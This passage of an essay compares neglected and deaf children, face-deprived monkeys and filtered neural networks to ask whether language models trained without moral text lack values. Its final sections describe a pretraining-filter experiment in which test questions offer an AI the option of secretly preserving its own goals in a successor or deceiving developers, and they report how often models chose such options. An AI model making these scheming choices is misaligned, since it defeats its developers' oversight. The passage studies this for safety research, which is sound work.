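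The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. When the Romanian adoptees were 15, their parents' ratings were above a suggested cut-off for high callousness, but their own ratings were not. The adolescents may have rated themselves too favorably, and their parents may have mistaken social awkwardness for coldness. Once the researchers controlled for IQ and attention problems, callousness at that age was not significantly associated with conduct disorder, a diagnosis based on persistent aggression and serious rule-breaking.

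The Bucharest trial provides the only randomised evidence on whether better care prevents callousness, and its result is mixed. At age 12, the fostered and care-as-usual children did not differ significantly in their average scores, but the care-as-usual children were 7.2 times more likely to score above a high cut-off. That cut-off was two standard deviations above the average, where few children in any group will score, so the ratio is based on small numbers. Foster care had more effect on boys than on girls. Among boys, the benefit seemed to come from how well carers had responded to their distress at age three and a half, not from how warm the carers were. This finding is weaker than the main one because the trial did not randomise how responsive carers would be.

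Some callousness may be a defence. Researchers distinguish children whose emotions have been muted from the start, probably for genetic reasons, from children who react strongly but have learned to suppress their feelings after abuse or neglect. Pasalich and colleagues suspect that the second pattern is common among children in care, but call this speculation. If they are right, a girl who shrugs when another child cries may feel something but suppress it.

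Over-friendliness and callousness don't reliably go together. In one clinical sample of 20 children, all 15 who had both the withdrawn and over-friendly forms of attachment disorder showed marked callous traits, but none of the 5 who were only over-friendly did. In the adoptees study, however, severely deprived adoptees who were still over-friendly at 23 scored higher for callousness than equally deprived adoptees who weren't.

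### Temper, helping and cooperation

Sonuga-Barke and colleagues tracked conduct problems such as dishonesty, fighting and defiance, but did not list them among the persistent effects. They did list over-friendliness, autistic symptoms, and inattention with overactivity. The Bucharest project did find effects on temper. When the adolescents were 16, they and their carers rated the adolescents' irritability on a scale from 0 to 12. The average was 3.8 in the care-as-usual group, 2.6 in the foster care group and 1.3 in the family-reared group. Because children were assigned at random to foster care or care as usual, Niu and colleagues can attribute the difference between those two groups to foster care, though the evidence is only just statistically significant.

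Circumstances also affect whether deprivation shows up in behaviour. Wade and colleagues counted stressful events in the children's lives at 12 and measured aggression and other outward behaviour problems at 16. In the care-as-usual group, each extra event predicted an increase in these problems of nearly a fifth of a standard deviation, even after adjusting for earlier behaviour. Fostered and family-reared adolescents showed no clear link. Events the child couldn't control, such as the death of a relative, mattered most. Two adolescents with similar early histories might therefore behave quite differently because one went through more stressful events.

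Kochukhova, Dyagileva and colleagues (2021), in *Better Language — Faster Helper*, observed helping in 49 toddlers from an institution in Crimea and 49 family-reared toddlers of the same age and sex, most of them between two and three and a half. An experimenter pretended to stir a cup of tea on top of a box, then dropped the spoon through a narrow hole as if by accident. Only the child could reach it, because the box was open on the child's side. For about the first ten seconds, the experimenter neither looked at the child nor spoke. If the child did nothing, she looked up and said, "I dropped the spoon."

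About 80% of the institution-reared toddlers returned the spoon, compared to 96% of the family-reared ones, and they took about as long to do it, an average of 15.5 seconds compared to 13.3. The toddlers who didn't help had weaker language. In an analysis that included both language ability and upbringing, only language ability predicted helping. Many of the toddlers who didn't help may not have understood what was going on, since the experimenter introduced the scene by talking about making tea.

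The institution may still have made a difference. Its toddlers scored far lower on language, possibly because so few adults talked to them. If so, the institution reduced helping by holding back language, and an analysis that adjusts for language removes that effect. Helping less because of weaker language would still be different from not caring whether the woman gets her spoon.

*Role of Institutionalization in Interoception, Emotion Regulation, and Prosocial Behavior* (Cuadros, Escobar-Falla and colleagues, 2026) found a gap in cooperation between 26 institutionalised children aged four to six in Cali, Colombia, and 25 who lived with their families. Each child and an experimenter held connected fishing rods and tried to catch as many rubber animals as they could in three minutes. Pairs with an institutionalised child caught 3.9 on average, and pairs with a family-reared child caught 5.6.

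The same children chose between one sticker now and three later. The institutionalised children chose to wait 53% of the time and the family-reared children 41%. The difference is not significant, so poor self-control is an unlikely explanation for the fishing result. Carers reported that the institutionalised children showed more avoidance and more physical outbursts when upset, and across the whole sample, children who showed more of either tended to catch fewer animals. But institution staff filled in the questionnaire for one group and parents for the other, and staff and parents may judge an outburst differently.

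The number of animals caught is an imperfect measure of cooperation, because a child who wants to help but handles the rod clumsily will catch few. Cuadros and colleagues also had no comparison group of vulnerable children living at home, so they could not separate the effect of the institution from that of whatever had brought the children there. The institution was a good one by their account, closer to a decent children's home than to the Romanian wards. That may explain why its children did as well as the others on several measures, and it makes the gap in cooperation harder to attribute to extreme deprivation.

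### Judging accidents

Few studies have asked deprived young people to make moral judgements. The most informative, *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* (Baez, Herrera and colleagues, 2018), tested 35 institutionalised boys and 22 boys living with their biological families. The boys were aged 12 to 19 and came from the same district of Cali, and the two groups had similar schooling and similar scores on a standard reasoning test.

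In one task, the boys read 24 short stories and rated a character's action in each from 1 (totally forbidden) to 7 (totally permissible). The stories varied in whether the character expected to cause harm and, independently, in whether harm resulted. The table illustrates the four combinations with invented stories about a wallet.

| Invented example | Harm intended | Harm caused | Institutionalised boys compared to family-reared boys |
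|---|---|---|---|
| Ana returns a wallet to its owner | No | No | No significant difference |
| Ana takes home a wallet she believes is her own, and the owner can't pay the rent | No | Yes | Judged it less permissible |
| Ana pockets a stranger's wallet, but it is empty | Yes | No | No significant difference |
| Ana steals a wallet with the rent money in it | Yes | Yes | No significant difference |

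The institutionalised boys were stricter than the family-reared boys only about accidents. They rated accidental harm as worse than a failed attempt to do harm, while the family-reared boys rated the failed attempt as worse. Children of about 4 also tend to judge by results, but between the ages of 5 and 11 they increasingly excuse people who meant no harm.

In the second task, the boys watched 11 short picture sequences in which one person hurt another on purpose, hurt them by accident, or did nothing harmful. After each, they said whether the act was deliberate, how bad the intention was and how much punishment it deserved. They also said how sad they felt for the victim and how upset they were. The institutionalised boys more often mistook accidents for deliberate acts and wanted more punishment for them. But Baez and colleagues found no difference between the groups in sadness for the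 victim, which they call empathic concern, or in how upset the boys felt.

To excuse an accident, a boy has to work out that the person didn't know what would happen, which takes theory of mind. He then has to let that count for more than the harm, which means holding back his first angry reaction. This takes executive function, a group of skills that includes keeping information in mind and resisting impulses. The institutionalised boys scored lower than the family-reared boys on tests of both. The theory of mind test showed 17 photographs of people's eyes and asked the boys to choose which of four words described what each person was thinking or feeling. The institutionalised boys got 7.8 right on average and the family-reared boys got 10.1, where guessing would give about 4.

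The two abilities seem to matter at different steps. Executive function predicted how well a boy recognised an accident as an accident, and adjusting for it removed the difference between the groups on this question. Theory of mind predicted how harshly he judged and punished accidents, though institutionalised boys remained somewhat harsher than family-reared boys with similar scores on both tests.

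The results from Baez and colleagues warrant caution. With only 57 boys, they could easily have missed a moderate difference in empathic concern. They acknowledge that the eyes test partly measures emotion recognition. They also excluded boys with a history of behavioural disorders, which may have removed those most affected by deprivation.

The boys also weren't assigned to the institution at random. They had entered at about ten and a half on average, because of extreme poverty, neglect or abuse, so most had spent their early years in troubled families rather than in an institution. Abuse suggests a different explanation for the result. A boy whose father hit him for dropping a plate has good evidence that people get punished even for accidents, so his harsh view of accidents might come from what he learned at home rather than from something he missed.

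### An uneven failure

These children varied widely. Fifteen of the adoptees who had spent more than six months in an institution, about a fifth, had none of the problems researchers looked for, at any age. But 28 of the Romanian adoptees had what researchers called quasi-autism, marked autistic features with an unusual amount of interest in approaching people. Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation*, followed 26 of them into adulthood. Only 57% had ever had a romantic relationship, compared with 86% of adoptees who had been through similar deprivation without developing quasi-autism. Both groups had spent about a year and a half in institutions on average, so the length of deprivation doesn't explain the difference between them. Yet the adults with quasi-autism were about as satisfied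 with their lives as the other adoptees.

The first premise of the argument about AI is therefore true only in a limited form. Severe deprivation makes certain social and moral problems more likely. It typically leaves a person with an uneven set of difficulties, such as treating strangers like family, misreading intentions or losing their temper under stress, but that person still objects to deliberate cruelty and often helps others. These children are not a precedent for expecting a model trained without moral text to have no values at all.

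We know least about whether deprived children are motivated by other people's interests. A questionnaire on callousness records how a child seems to a parent or carer. The accident stories measure judgement, and the question about sadness relies on boys describing their own feelings. Returning a spoon is behaviour, but a toddler may do it out of concern, because it is fun, or because adults usually want things handed back. None of these studies varied whether anyone was watching or what the child would give up by helping, so we can't tell these motives apart.

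## Developmental damage and missing information

The argument about AI assumes that neglected children are impaired because they lack social input. A neglected infant does miss information about people, such as what a frown means or when to forgive an accident. But the infant also misses care that keeps its body and brain in working order. Without that care, a child may suffer developmental damage, which is general harm to a growing brain or body that makes it harder to learn anything. If this damage causes most of the social and moral problems of neglected children, we can learn little from them about a model whose training data merely leaves something out.

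Experiments on animals show that mothers do much more than teach. Nelson and colleagues describe how Hofer separated the effects of a mother rat's milk, warmth, smell and movements, and found that each regulated some part of her pups' physiology. Other researchers removed rhesus monkey mothers from their infants' social groups one week, one month or three months after birth. Many of the infants' abnormalities lasted into adulthood and were associated with sparser branching of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and self-control. Text about mothers doesn't regulate anything in a language model, so removing it from the training data can't cause this kind of damage.

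### Brain size, stress and growth

In *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, Mackes, Golm and colleagues (2020) scanned 67 Romanian adoptees who had lived in institutions and 21 UK adoptees, all young adults from the English and Romanian Adoptees study. More than twenty years after adoption, the Romanian adoptees' brains were on average 8.57% smaller than the UK adoptees'. Each extra month of deprivation was associated with a further reduction of 3 cubic centimetres (0.27%), which would amount to about 72 cubic centimetres over two years.

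The Romanian adoptees' IQs were also about 11 points lower. In a statistical model, brain volume accounted for about half of that gap and for some of the adoptees' inattention and overactivity, as we would expect if deprivation had harmed learning in general. It did not account for their autistic symptoms, so some of their social problems may have a different cause. But the scanned group was small and did not differ significantly from the UK adoptees in autistic symptoms.

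Their brains looked damaged in some respects but not others. One region of the right temporal lobe was larger than expected for their brain size, and adoptees with a larger region had fewer attention problems, possibly because the brain had compensated. Mackes, Mehta and colleagues (2022), in *A Prospective Study of the Impact of Severe Childhood Deprivation*, later found less white matter (the wiring between brain regions) in many parts of the brain, but its microscopic organisation was normal.

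The Bucharest trial provides stronger evidence that care causes such differences. *Caregiving Quality and Adolescent Cortical Structure* reports that random assignment to foster care partly remedied the adolescents' structural brain development. Foster care also affected the children's physical responses to stress. The Conversation's *Fostering before the age of two helps children in institutional care* describes a comparison of 43 children from the care-as-usual group, 48 from the foster care group and 47 who had never lived in an institution. Under social pressure, the care-as-usual children had unusually weak responses, including in cortisol, a stress hormone, while the fostered children's responses were close to normal.

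Stress results from elsewhere are less consistent. *Early childhood stress responses to psychosocial stressors* reviewed four studies of adopted and institution-reared children. Across those studies, two findings showed stronger responses, five showed weaker ones and six showed no difference.

Deprivation also affected growth and executive function. Sonuga-Barke, Hanc and colleagues followed the Romanian adoptees' heights into adulthood and found that the stunting lasted (*Severe deprivation in early childhood leads to permanent growth stunting*, 2021). Nelson and colleagues reported that foster care in Bucharest did little to improve most executive functions. A child with weak executive function will have trouble with arithmetic and following directions as well as with moral questions, so the deficit looks more like damage than missing knowledge of people.

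### Whether hunger explains the harm

About 69% of the Romanian adoptees were seriously underweight when they reached the UK, so malnutrition is an obvious possible cause of the damage. Mackes and colleagues found no significant link between a child's weight on arrival and adult brain volume, and adjusting for weight didn't change their findings. But the link only narrowly missed significance. If there were no real link, chance would produce one at least this strong about 6% of the time, and the usual cutoff is 5%. The researchers also had no record of the children's diets, and a child of normal weight can still be iron deficient.

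A more direct approach is to change the care while keeping the food the same. *Case report* (McCall, Groark and colleagues, 2022) describes a project that did this in two institutions in Kazakhstan, which also kept medical care the same. Under the old system, nine to twelve carers looked after a group of about twelve children, usually with different carers every day. The new groups had six or seven children of mixed ages and two main carers, at least one of whom was there each day. Trainers encouraged the staff to be warm and responsive.

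Before the project, children in these institutions were shorter and lighter than about 84% of children living in families, and they stayed that way as they got older. Only 11 children experienced the full changes for at least four months before they turned two. Six of them started in their first year, and four of those six gained 1.5 to 2 standard deviations in height, enough to move a child from the shortest 3% to near the average.

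Eleven children is a small sample, nobody assigned them at random, and nobody measured how the carers behaved. But McCall and colleagues point to a larger study in St Petersburg that also improved care without changing nutrition, and its children developed much better than untreated children. Nutrition could still have contributed, because children who are served the same food don't necessarily eat the same amount. A carer who knows an infant and has time to feed it may get it to eat more.

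*Emotional Deprivation in Children* describes 65 children adopted by families within Romania, mainly from orphanages. All were short for their age but had a normal weight for their length, which hunger alone would not explain. They had lost about one month of growth for every three months in the orphanage. The same review notes that older observations favour malnutrition as the explanation in younger infants.

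*The Impact of Nutritional Status and Longitudinal Recovery*, by contrast, found that the more malnourished internationally adopted children were, judging by their body measurements, the further behind they were in mental and motor development. This link persisted as the children caught up. But if poor care can stunt a child who has enough food, body measurements partly reflect poor care. *Stunting, underweight and thinness in internationally adopted children* treats stunting as the combined result of poor nutrition, repeated infections and inadequate care. Short, thin children in institutions probably also weren't held very much.

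Malnutrition therefore seems to explain some of the harm but not all of it. The type of institution may also matter a great deal. In *A new look at the supposed risks of early institutional rearing*, Woodhouse, Miah and Rutter compared long-term studies from Romania, Greece, and Hong Kong and China, with strikingly different results. They asked whether the risks come from living in an institution itself or only from the pervasive deprivation that went with it in Romania.

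Ruling out hunger still wouldn't show that missing information caused the harm. Mackes and colleagues list three possible explanations that they say their data can't distinguish: the brain lacked experiences it needs to develop normally, it adapted to early deprivation in ways that would help in a harsh world later, or stress damaged it. Premise 2 is therefore well supported if it means that a lack of care harms children. But the argument about training data depends on a different reading, that children fail because they never received certain information, and the support for that is much weaker.

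### How two children reach the same wrong judgement

Damage and missing information can produce the same answer to a moral question. Suppose two girls hear that Ana took home a wallet she believed was her own, and that the real owner then couldn't pay the rent. Both say Ana did something terrible and deserves punishment.

One of them, Mira, has never learned that honest mistakes deserve less blame, because nobody around her has ever excused an accident or explained one. The other, Lena, knows this, but by the time she has heard about the unpaid rent, she has lost track of what Ana believed or is too angry to let it count. The institutionalised boys in Colombia who judged accidents harshly had low scores for both theory of mind and executive function, so some of them may have been like Mira and others like Lena.

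de Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, found that both kinds of ability matter for a skill that judging accidents requires. They tested 258 children aged three to five from poor communities several times over several months. In a false-belief task, a child sees somebody put an object in one place and leave. Another person moves it, and the child has to say where the first person will look. To answer correctly, the child has to represent a belief that it knows to be false and resist pointing to where the object really is.

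At the start, children did better if they had a large vocabulary, good inhibitory control (the ability to hold back a tempting response), and an understanding of sentences such as "Ana thought that the wallet was hers". That sentence can be true even if the wallet wasn't Ana's, so it gives a child a way to express a mistaken belief. By the third round of tests, understanding these sentences had the largest direct effect, while earlier vocabulary and inhibitory control contributed indirectly. A child can therefore fail the task because it lacks self-control or because it lacks language, which it has to learn from other people.

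More tests could show which explanation fits Mira and which fits Lena.

| Further test (invented example) | Mira, who never learned that mistakes excuse | Lena, who can't keep Ana's belief in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Remind her of Ana's belief just before asking | Still condemns Ana | Excuses Ana |
| Ask her to repeat a list of numbers backwards | Normal score | Low score |
| Spend six weeks reading her stories about honest mistakes | Starts to excuse Ana | Improves little on long stories |

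The two problems are harder to separate in real children. If Lena's memory has been weak since infancy, she will also have learned less from every conversation about mistakes, and by the age of ten she may be missing the same information as Mira. This makes it hard to tell how far results from severely deprived institutions reflect damage and how far they reflect missing information. It is easier to start with children and animals who missed one particular thing.

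### Monkeys reared by people in masks

The closest animal counterpart to a data ablation is an experiment that Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) describe in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*. They and their colleagues raised macaques from birth without letting them see faces. The carers wore masks, but their hands and bodies were visible. Room dividers hid the other monkeys, although the young macaques could still hear and smell them.

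A normal macaque's temporal lobe contains patches of hundreds of thousands of neurons that respond more strongly to faces than to anything else. Other patches respond most strongly to hands, bodies or scenes. After a year, brain scans showed that the monkeys in the experiment had no face patches, although their patches for hands, bodies and scenes had formed in the usual places. When free to look anywhere, they looked mostly at hands, whereas normal monkeys looked mostly at faces.

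The missing face patches are good evidence of an effect of missing experience, because a general injury to the visual system would be unlikely to spare responses to hands and scenes. Arcaro and Livingstone also report the reverse effect. Young monkeys trained to tell human symbols apart developed patches for those symbols, which evolution can't have prepared them to recognise. Arcaro and Livingstone think the brain starts with general maps of visual space, and experience determines what each part specialises in.

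Some signs of face perception survive without experience of faces. *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that went several months without seeing a face and still preferred faces to other things. Those monkeys belonged to a different species, and an inborn attraction to face-like shapes could exist before any specialised patch develops. The masked-carer experiment also deprived its monkeys of more than faces, because they couldn't see other monkeys.

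### Deaf children who learned to sign late

Many deaf children are born to hearing parents who know no sign language. Such a child may have devoted parents, good food and plenty of toys, but follow very little of what anyone says for years. The child misses a great deal of talk about minds, such as "she thought it was hers" and "he didn't mean to". Researchers compare these children, known as late signers, with native signers, who are deaf children whose deaf relatives sign with them at home.

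Meristo and Surian (2025) review this research in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*. In one of the best-known studies, Peterson and Siegal gave children three false-belief tasks. The 34 late signers, who were nine on average, averaged 1.44 passes, compared with 2.73 for the 11 native signers and 2.52 for hearing children half the late signers' age. The late and native signers had similar non-verbal IQs, and their teachers rated their current language skills about equally.

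Morgan and Kegl found a starker contrast among 22 deaf people in Nicaragua, aged 7 to 39. Half had learned Nicaraguan Sign Language before age 10 and half after age 12. In one cartoon, a boy hooks an old boot but thinks he has caught a fish. Participants had to point to a picture of what the boy was thinking about. Ten of the 11 early learners passed, compared with 4 of the 11 late learners. Everyone answered correctly when the character's belief was true, so the late learners seem to have understood the task.

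The late learners mentioned characters' mental states when they retold a silent cartoon, but they often left out deception and lack of knowledge, and lack of knowledge is what excuses Ana for taking the wallet.

These results don't show whether late language delays theory of mind itself or only makes tests that use language harder. Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure*, a study of 33 children aged 4 to 12, all fluent in American Sign Language. Twelve had learned it late, with first exposure between the ages of three months and seven years. Such children are rare, and finding these took four years.

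In a test based on signed stories, children with longer delays did worse, even after adjusting for age and signing skill. Late signers got 70% of the moral questions right, and native signers got 91%. In a test that used pictures and very little language, the two groups scored 74% and 73% on moral questions. The moral comparison was exploratory, and the effect of delay didn't differ significantly between moral questions and other questions. Richardson and colleagues also found no effect on false-belief questions, where Peterson and Siegal had found a large one.

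The brain scans covered only 8 late signers and 16 native signers. In adults, a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds strongly to stories about what people think and much less to stories about their looks or friendships. The native-signing children already had this pattern. In the late signers, the region responded strongly to both kinds of story, as it does in younger hearing children. The late signers averaged about 26 on a scale of how selective the response was, and the native signers averaged about 55. But children with more selective responses didn't do better on the behavioural tests, and the two groups' brains didn't respond differently to a film without language.

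The late signers' other abilities were mostly intact. Richardson and colleagues found no effect of delay on executive function or spatial memory. Children with longer delays had slightly lower non-verbal IQs, but adjusting for this did not remove the effect of delay on the signed test. Unlike many children from institutions, these children had no broad impairment that could easily explain their difficulty understanding other people's minds.

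### Contrary results, and another possible cause

Early sign language at home isn't always enough for deaf children to do well on theory of mind tests. Meristo and Surian describe native signers in Estonia whose schools taught through speech and lip-reading. These children scored 4.46 out of 8, about the same as late signers. Native signers at schools that also used sign language scored 6.59. In a study of 94 deaf college students, the age at which they had learned to sign didn't predict their scores. However, the analysis included students who had misunderstood the stories, and the tests may have depended on written English.

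Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly, have had mixed results too. In one study, 25 children who got implants at about a year old did nearly as well as hearing children. *Theory of Mind and Parental Mental-State Talk in Children with CIs* (Pluta, Krysztofiak and colleagues, 2023) compared 39 children who had received implants between 5 and 20 months with 52 hearing children. The children with implants were still behind, according to their parents' ratings. The two groups of parents mentioned thoughts and emotions about equally often when reading a storybook with their child. Among the children with implants, those whose parents talked more about emotions had higher scores. It may therefore matter how much of the talk each child could follow, as well as how much the parents produced.

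Some late signers may also understand more than the standard tests show. Meristo and Surian mention children who failed false-belief tasks but gave good explanations when they saw someone act on a mistaken belief.

Research on blind children raises a more serious difficulty. They also tend to do badly on theory of mind tests, which researchers for years attributed to missing visual experience. Then one study compared children whose blindness came from a problem in the eyeball with children who had damage to the retina or optic tract. Only the children with neural damage were delayed, although both groups had missed about the same visual experience. Meristo and Surian point out that nobody has made this comparison in deaf children, so differences in the nervous system might explain some of their delay too.

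Training studies are evidence against damage as the main cause. Wellman and Peterson spent six weeks teaching deaf children of hearing parents about beliefs, using pictures of people with thought bubbles. The children's average score on false-belief tasks rose from 1.15 to 2.08 out of 3, while children in the control groups improved little or not at all. Six weeks of lessons would probably not repair a general inability to learn, but they could easily supply information the children had been missing.

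### Selective deprivation is the better comparison

Romanian institutions deprived infants of food, touch, toys, conversation and a regular carer all at once, and the effects appeared in their height, IQ, attention and friendships. Late signers missed mainly conversation, and their clearest difficulties were in reasoning about minds. The macaques missed mainly faces, and they lacked face patches. More selective deprivation tends to go with a more specific deficit, and it is a better comparison for a model trained on incomplete data.

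This pattern comes from a handful of very different cases, and researchers find specific deficits partly because they look for them. Missing conversation is also a large loss. Several studies have found weaker executive function in late signers, although native signers do about as well as hearing children. Missing language can therefore impair general skills even in a well-fed, well-loved child, presumably because people use language to direct their own attention as well as to learn about others.

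None of these cases removed moral input. A late signer still sees one brother share his biscuits and another get a stern look for snatching them. The macaque experimenters measured where the monkeys looked and how their brains responded, not how they treated others. The evidence therefore concerns abilities used in moral judgement, such as recognising a mistaken belief. A late signer who blames Ana for an honest mistake may still care about the wallet's owner as much as anyone else does.

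### What would count as damage in a model

A language model doesn't go hungry or have stress hormones, which rules out some of the causes of developmental damage in children but not the effect, a general loss of the ability to learn. Training can produce a model that is bad at everything, for instance if there is too little text or the settings are badly chosen. It would take an experiment to find out whether removing social or moral text has a similar effect.

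The simplest test is to measure skills unrelated to the missing text. Suppose a model trained on everything scores 80 on questions about honest mistakes and 70 on arithmetic and chemistry. If a filtered model scores 60 and 70, it has a specific gap. If it scores 60 and 45, the low score on honest mistakes may only reflect that the model is weaker overall. The model would then resemble a child whose IQ has fallen along with everything else.

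Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, ran a test of this kind on a network that classifies images. They removed every picture containing a human or primate face, including cartoons, which left about 663,000 of the 1.28 million training pictures. After training the network on these, they kept the visual features it had learned and trained a new final classifier on 205 categories, one of which was faces. Its overall accuracy was 67.4%, compared to 68.6% for a network trained on all the pictures. This difference is small enough to be chance, so by this measure, removing nearly half the training pictures had not damaged the network.

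The effect on faces was more specific, and smaller than in the macaques. The deprived network recognised 86.5% of faces as faces, compared to 93.9% for the normal one, but was slightly better at telling 133 people apart. A few of its internal units still responded most strongly to faces, but only 1.29 times as strongly as to the next best category, compared to 3.63 times in the normal network. It also processed faces more like other objects, and responded about equally to upright and upside-down faces. The final classifier did train on some faces, so these scores show what the network could do after a little training on them.

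It is harder to choose unrelated skills for a language model. If researchers remove all text about people, they also remove most stories, most dialogue and most uses of "she" and "they". The model might then fail the question about Ana because it can't work out who had the wallet. This drop in reading comprehension would look like damage, but the model might only lack examples of how stories work.

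Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the filtered and full models the same extra training in the missing skill, using plain stories with no moral content, and comparing how quickly each improves. If the filtered model catches up easily, it was only missing examples. If it keeps learning more slowly, including on unrelated material such as a new programming language, the filtering has impaired its ability to learn. Until an experiment includes tests like these, the claim that models have no developmental damage is an assumption, and a filtered model's low moral score could reflect either missing examples or impaired learning, as could a neglected child's harsh moral judgment.

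## What happens when social or moral text is removed from training

The direct way to find out whether a model needs moral text is to train one without it. The experiments that come closest remove text about AI, vary the amount of abusive text from one internet forum, or use only text printed before a certain year. None of them removes moral or social text in general, so we can't learn from them how a model without it would behave. But they show how models respond to gaps in their training data, and the results often differ from what a comparison with neglected children would suggest.

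### Running a data ablation

Researchers first have to decide what to remove. They could define a narrow target, such as documents about lost wallets, quite precisely, but the model could still learn about honesty from stories about borrowed lawnmowers. A broad target, such as all text that expresses a view about right and wrong, would include most novels, much of the news and nearly every advice column.

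Researchers then need a filter that can sort millions of documents automatically. Tice and colleagues used a list of terms. Some terms removed a document on their own, including the names of AI companies and of fictional machines such as HAL 9000. Others worked only in pairs, so a document about a robot stayed in unless it also contained a word like "kills" or "dangerous". The team checked the list against 529 hand-labelled documents, aiming to catch all 230 that showed misbehaving AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while losing less than a tenth of the training data. The final list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text.

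A filter designed to miss nothing also removes a lot of unrelated text. "Transformer" was on the list because it names a type of neural network, but the word also refers to a piece of electrical equipment. The filter also removed a podcast transcript in which the host advertises a free course on building relationships just before a discussion of war between humans and another intelligent species, so the model lost some social advice too. A moral filter would make such mistakes far more often, because words like "fair", "right" and "good" have common non-moral uses, as in "fair weather", "right turn" and "good soup".

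The third step is to replace the lost text. Tice and colleagues had 453.5 billion tokens after filtering and repeated some documents to return to 500 billion. A stricter design would add a control model that loses a random 9.3% of its documents and repeats others to replace them. If the control also behaved differently from the unfiltered model, the repetition would be part of the cause.

Then the researchers train the matched models, ideally several times each. Training one of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of processor time and cost roughly $35,000, so the team trained each only once.

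The last step is testing, which should begin with whether the filter worked. A good example comes from Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, who trained small models on Polish text published between 1800 and 1918 and measured how well they predicted vocabulary from before and after the cutoff. The measure was

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 p_\theta(\text{text})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}},$$

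where a higher number means that the model finds the text more surprising. The largest model scored 0.89 on terms from the period and 3.95 on later ones. A modern Polish model scored 1.39 and 1.26, so it found the two about equally easy. But the later terms came from the list that Kocur had used to filter the data, so the result might only have shown that those exact words were missing. Kocur therefore tried 14 later words that the filter had never looked for, such as the Polish for "radar" and "nylon", and the model scored 4.00. The gap in its knowledge extended well beyond the listed words.

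After that come tests of the target ability and, to check for general damage, of unrelated abilities.

### Moral information in ordinary text

Information that a filter was meant to remove can still reach the model by another route, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a filter deletes every essay, sermon and advice column about found property. The training data will still include thrillers in which the detective distrusts a man for keeping a purse he found on a train, and statutes that set a penalty for keeping lost goods. It may also include a joke about a man who finds a wallet full of cash, prays for guidance, and searches for the owner for almost a full minute, which is funny only to people who expect a longer search.

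Ordinary verbs carry moral information too. "She took the wallet" and "she stole the wallet" can describe the same hand movement, but "stole" tends to appear near mentions of police, apologies and shame, while "took" can appear in any context. To predict which verb comes next, a model has to learn something about when people think taking is wrong. The same is true of "owe", "betray", "forgive" and "cheat". A filter that removed every document containing such words would remove most writing about people.

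Even a very accurate filter would leave a lot of moral text in the training data. If 5% of a 500-billion-token collection is moral text and a filter removes 99% of that text, 250 million tokens remain, about as much text as 2,000 novels.

The best evidence of leakage comes from models trained only on old text, where leakage is easier to recognise. Kocur excluded 3,733 documents, and the number of remaining documents that mentioned Hitler fell from 331 to zero. But at least 90 later documents got through. Eleven of them were volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s, which the library's catalogue had dated by the original work, not the translation. There were also false alarms. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the Polish press of 1914, and one comic story from 1905 was set in 1953.

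*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble with TypewriterLM, a model of 7.24 billion parameters trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. The model showed knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The team traced both to long-running publications that the catalogue dated by their first volume. The paper warns that social values from after 1913 may have leaked in too. Those would be harder to detect, because someone would have to get the model to express a value and then judge whether it was too modern. Anyone filtering out moral text would face this problem with everything they tried to remove.

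Deleting the documents that most resemble a model's moral answers probably wouldn't work either. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, traced more than 26,000 responses to moral questions back to training data and found only about 3% verbatim overlap, so the models were mostly not reciting. The low overlap doesn't tell us how many documents contributed to each answer, since a model could paraphrase a single essay, but it does mean searching for matching sentences won't find most of the relevant text.

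### Removing text about AI

Tice and colleagues' experiment is the most complete of these ablations. It tested the unfiltered and filtered models, along with the two trained on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly or well. The test had 4,174 two-option questions. In one, an AI system is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals in it.

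A language model wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources about AI safety. For each of these, the team generated roughly 2,800 documents about an AI that chose well in a comparable situation, and a similar number about one that chose badly. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether a model learned something more general than how AI systems behave in the situations it had read about.

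| Misaligned choices (%) | Base model, article questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Bad examples added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Good examples added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

Filtering lowered the rate on both sets of questions, but adding good examples lowered it much further. On the article questions, the filtered model's rate was more than three times that of the model with good examples. Tice and colleagues point out that their good examples often show an AI considering the harmful action and then rejecting it. The filtered model was trained on almost no text about AI systems in such situations, good or bad.

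The type of good example also seems to matter. The team tried fiction, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion, but it helped far less than the documents written around the test situations. Much of the fiction was plot and scenery, and its situations had less in common with the test. The model may also have been too small to generalize from stories about a loyal companion to refusing to deceive its developers.

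With two options, random choice gives 50%. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to that, and so is the 51% of the model with bad examples, so neither figure shows a strong preference for misbehaviour. A model can also reach 50% by always picking the first option, because the team asked every question in both orders. If a model answers by position on a share $q$ of the questions and chooses the misaligned option at a rate $r$ on the rest, it scores

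$$m = 0.5q + (1-q)r.$$

Tice and colleagues found that the position of the answer options influenced the unfiltered model the most, which would push its score towards 50%. This probably explains only a small part of the difference between its score and the filtered model's. For most prompts, the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. A model that picked it 60% of the time would be answering by position on about a fifth of the questions, which would turn a true rate of 30% into a score of 34%.

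The evidence that bad examples cause misbehaviour is weaker than the evidence that good examples prevent it. Adding bad examples throughout training raised the misbehaviour rate by 6 points on the article questions and barely changed it on the held-out questions. However, adding them only at midtraining raised the rate on the article questions to 67%, well above chance.

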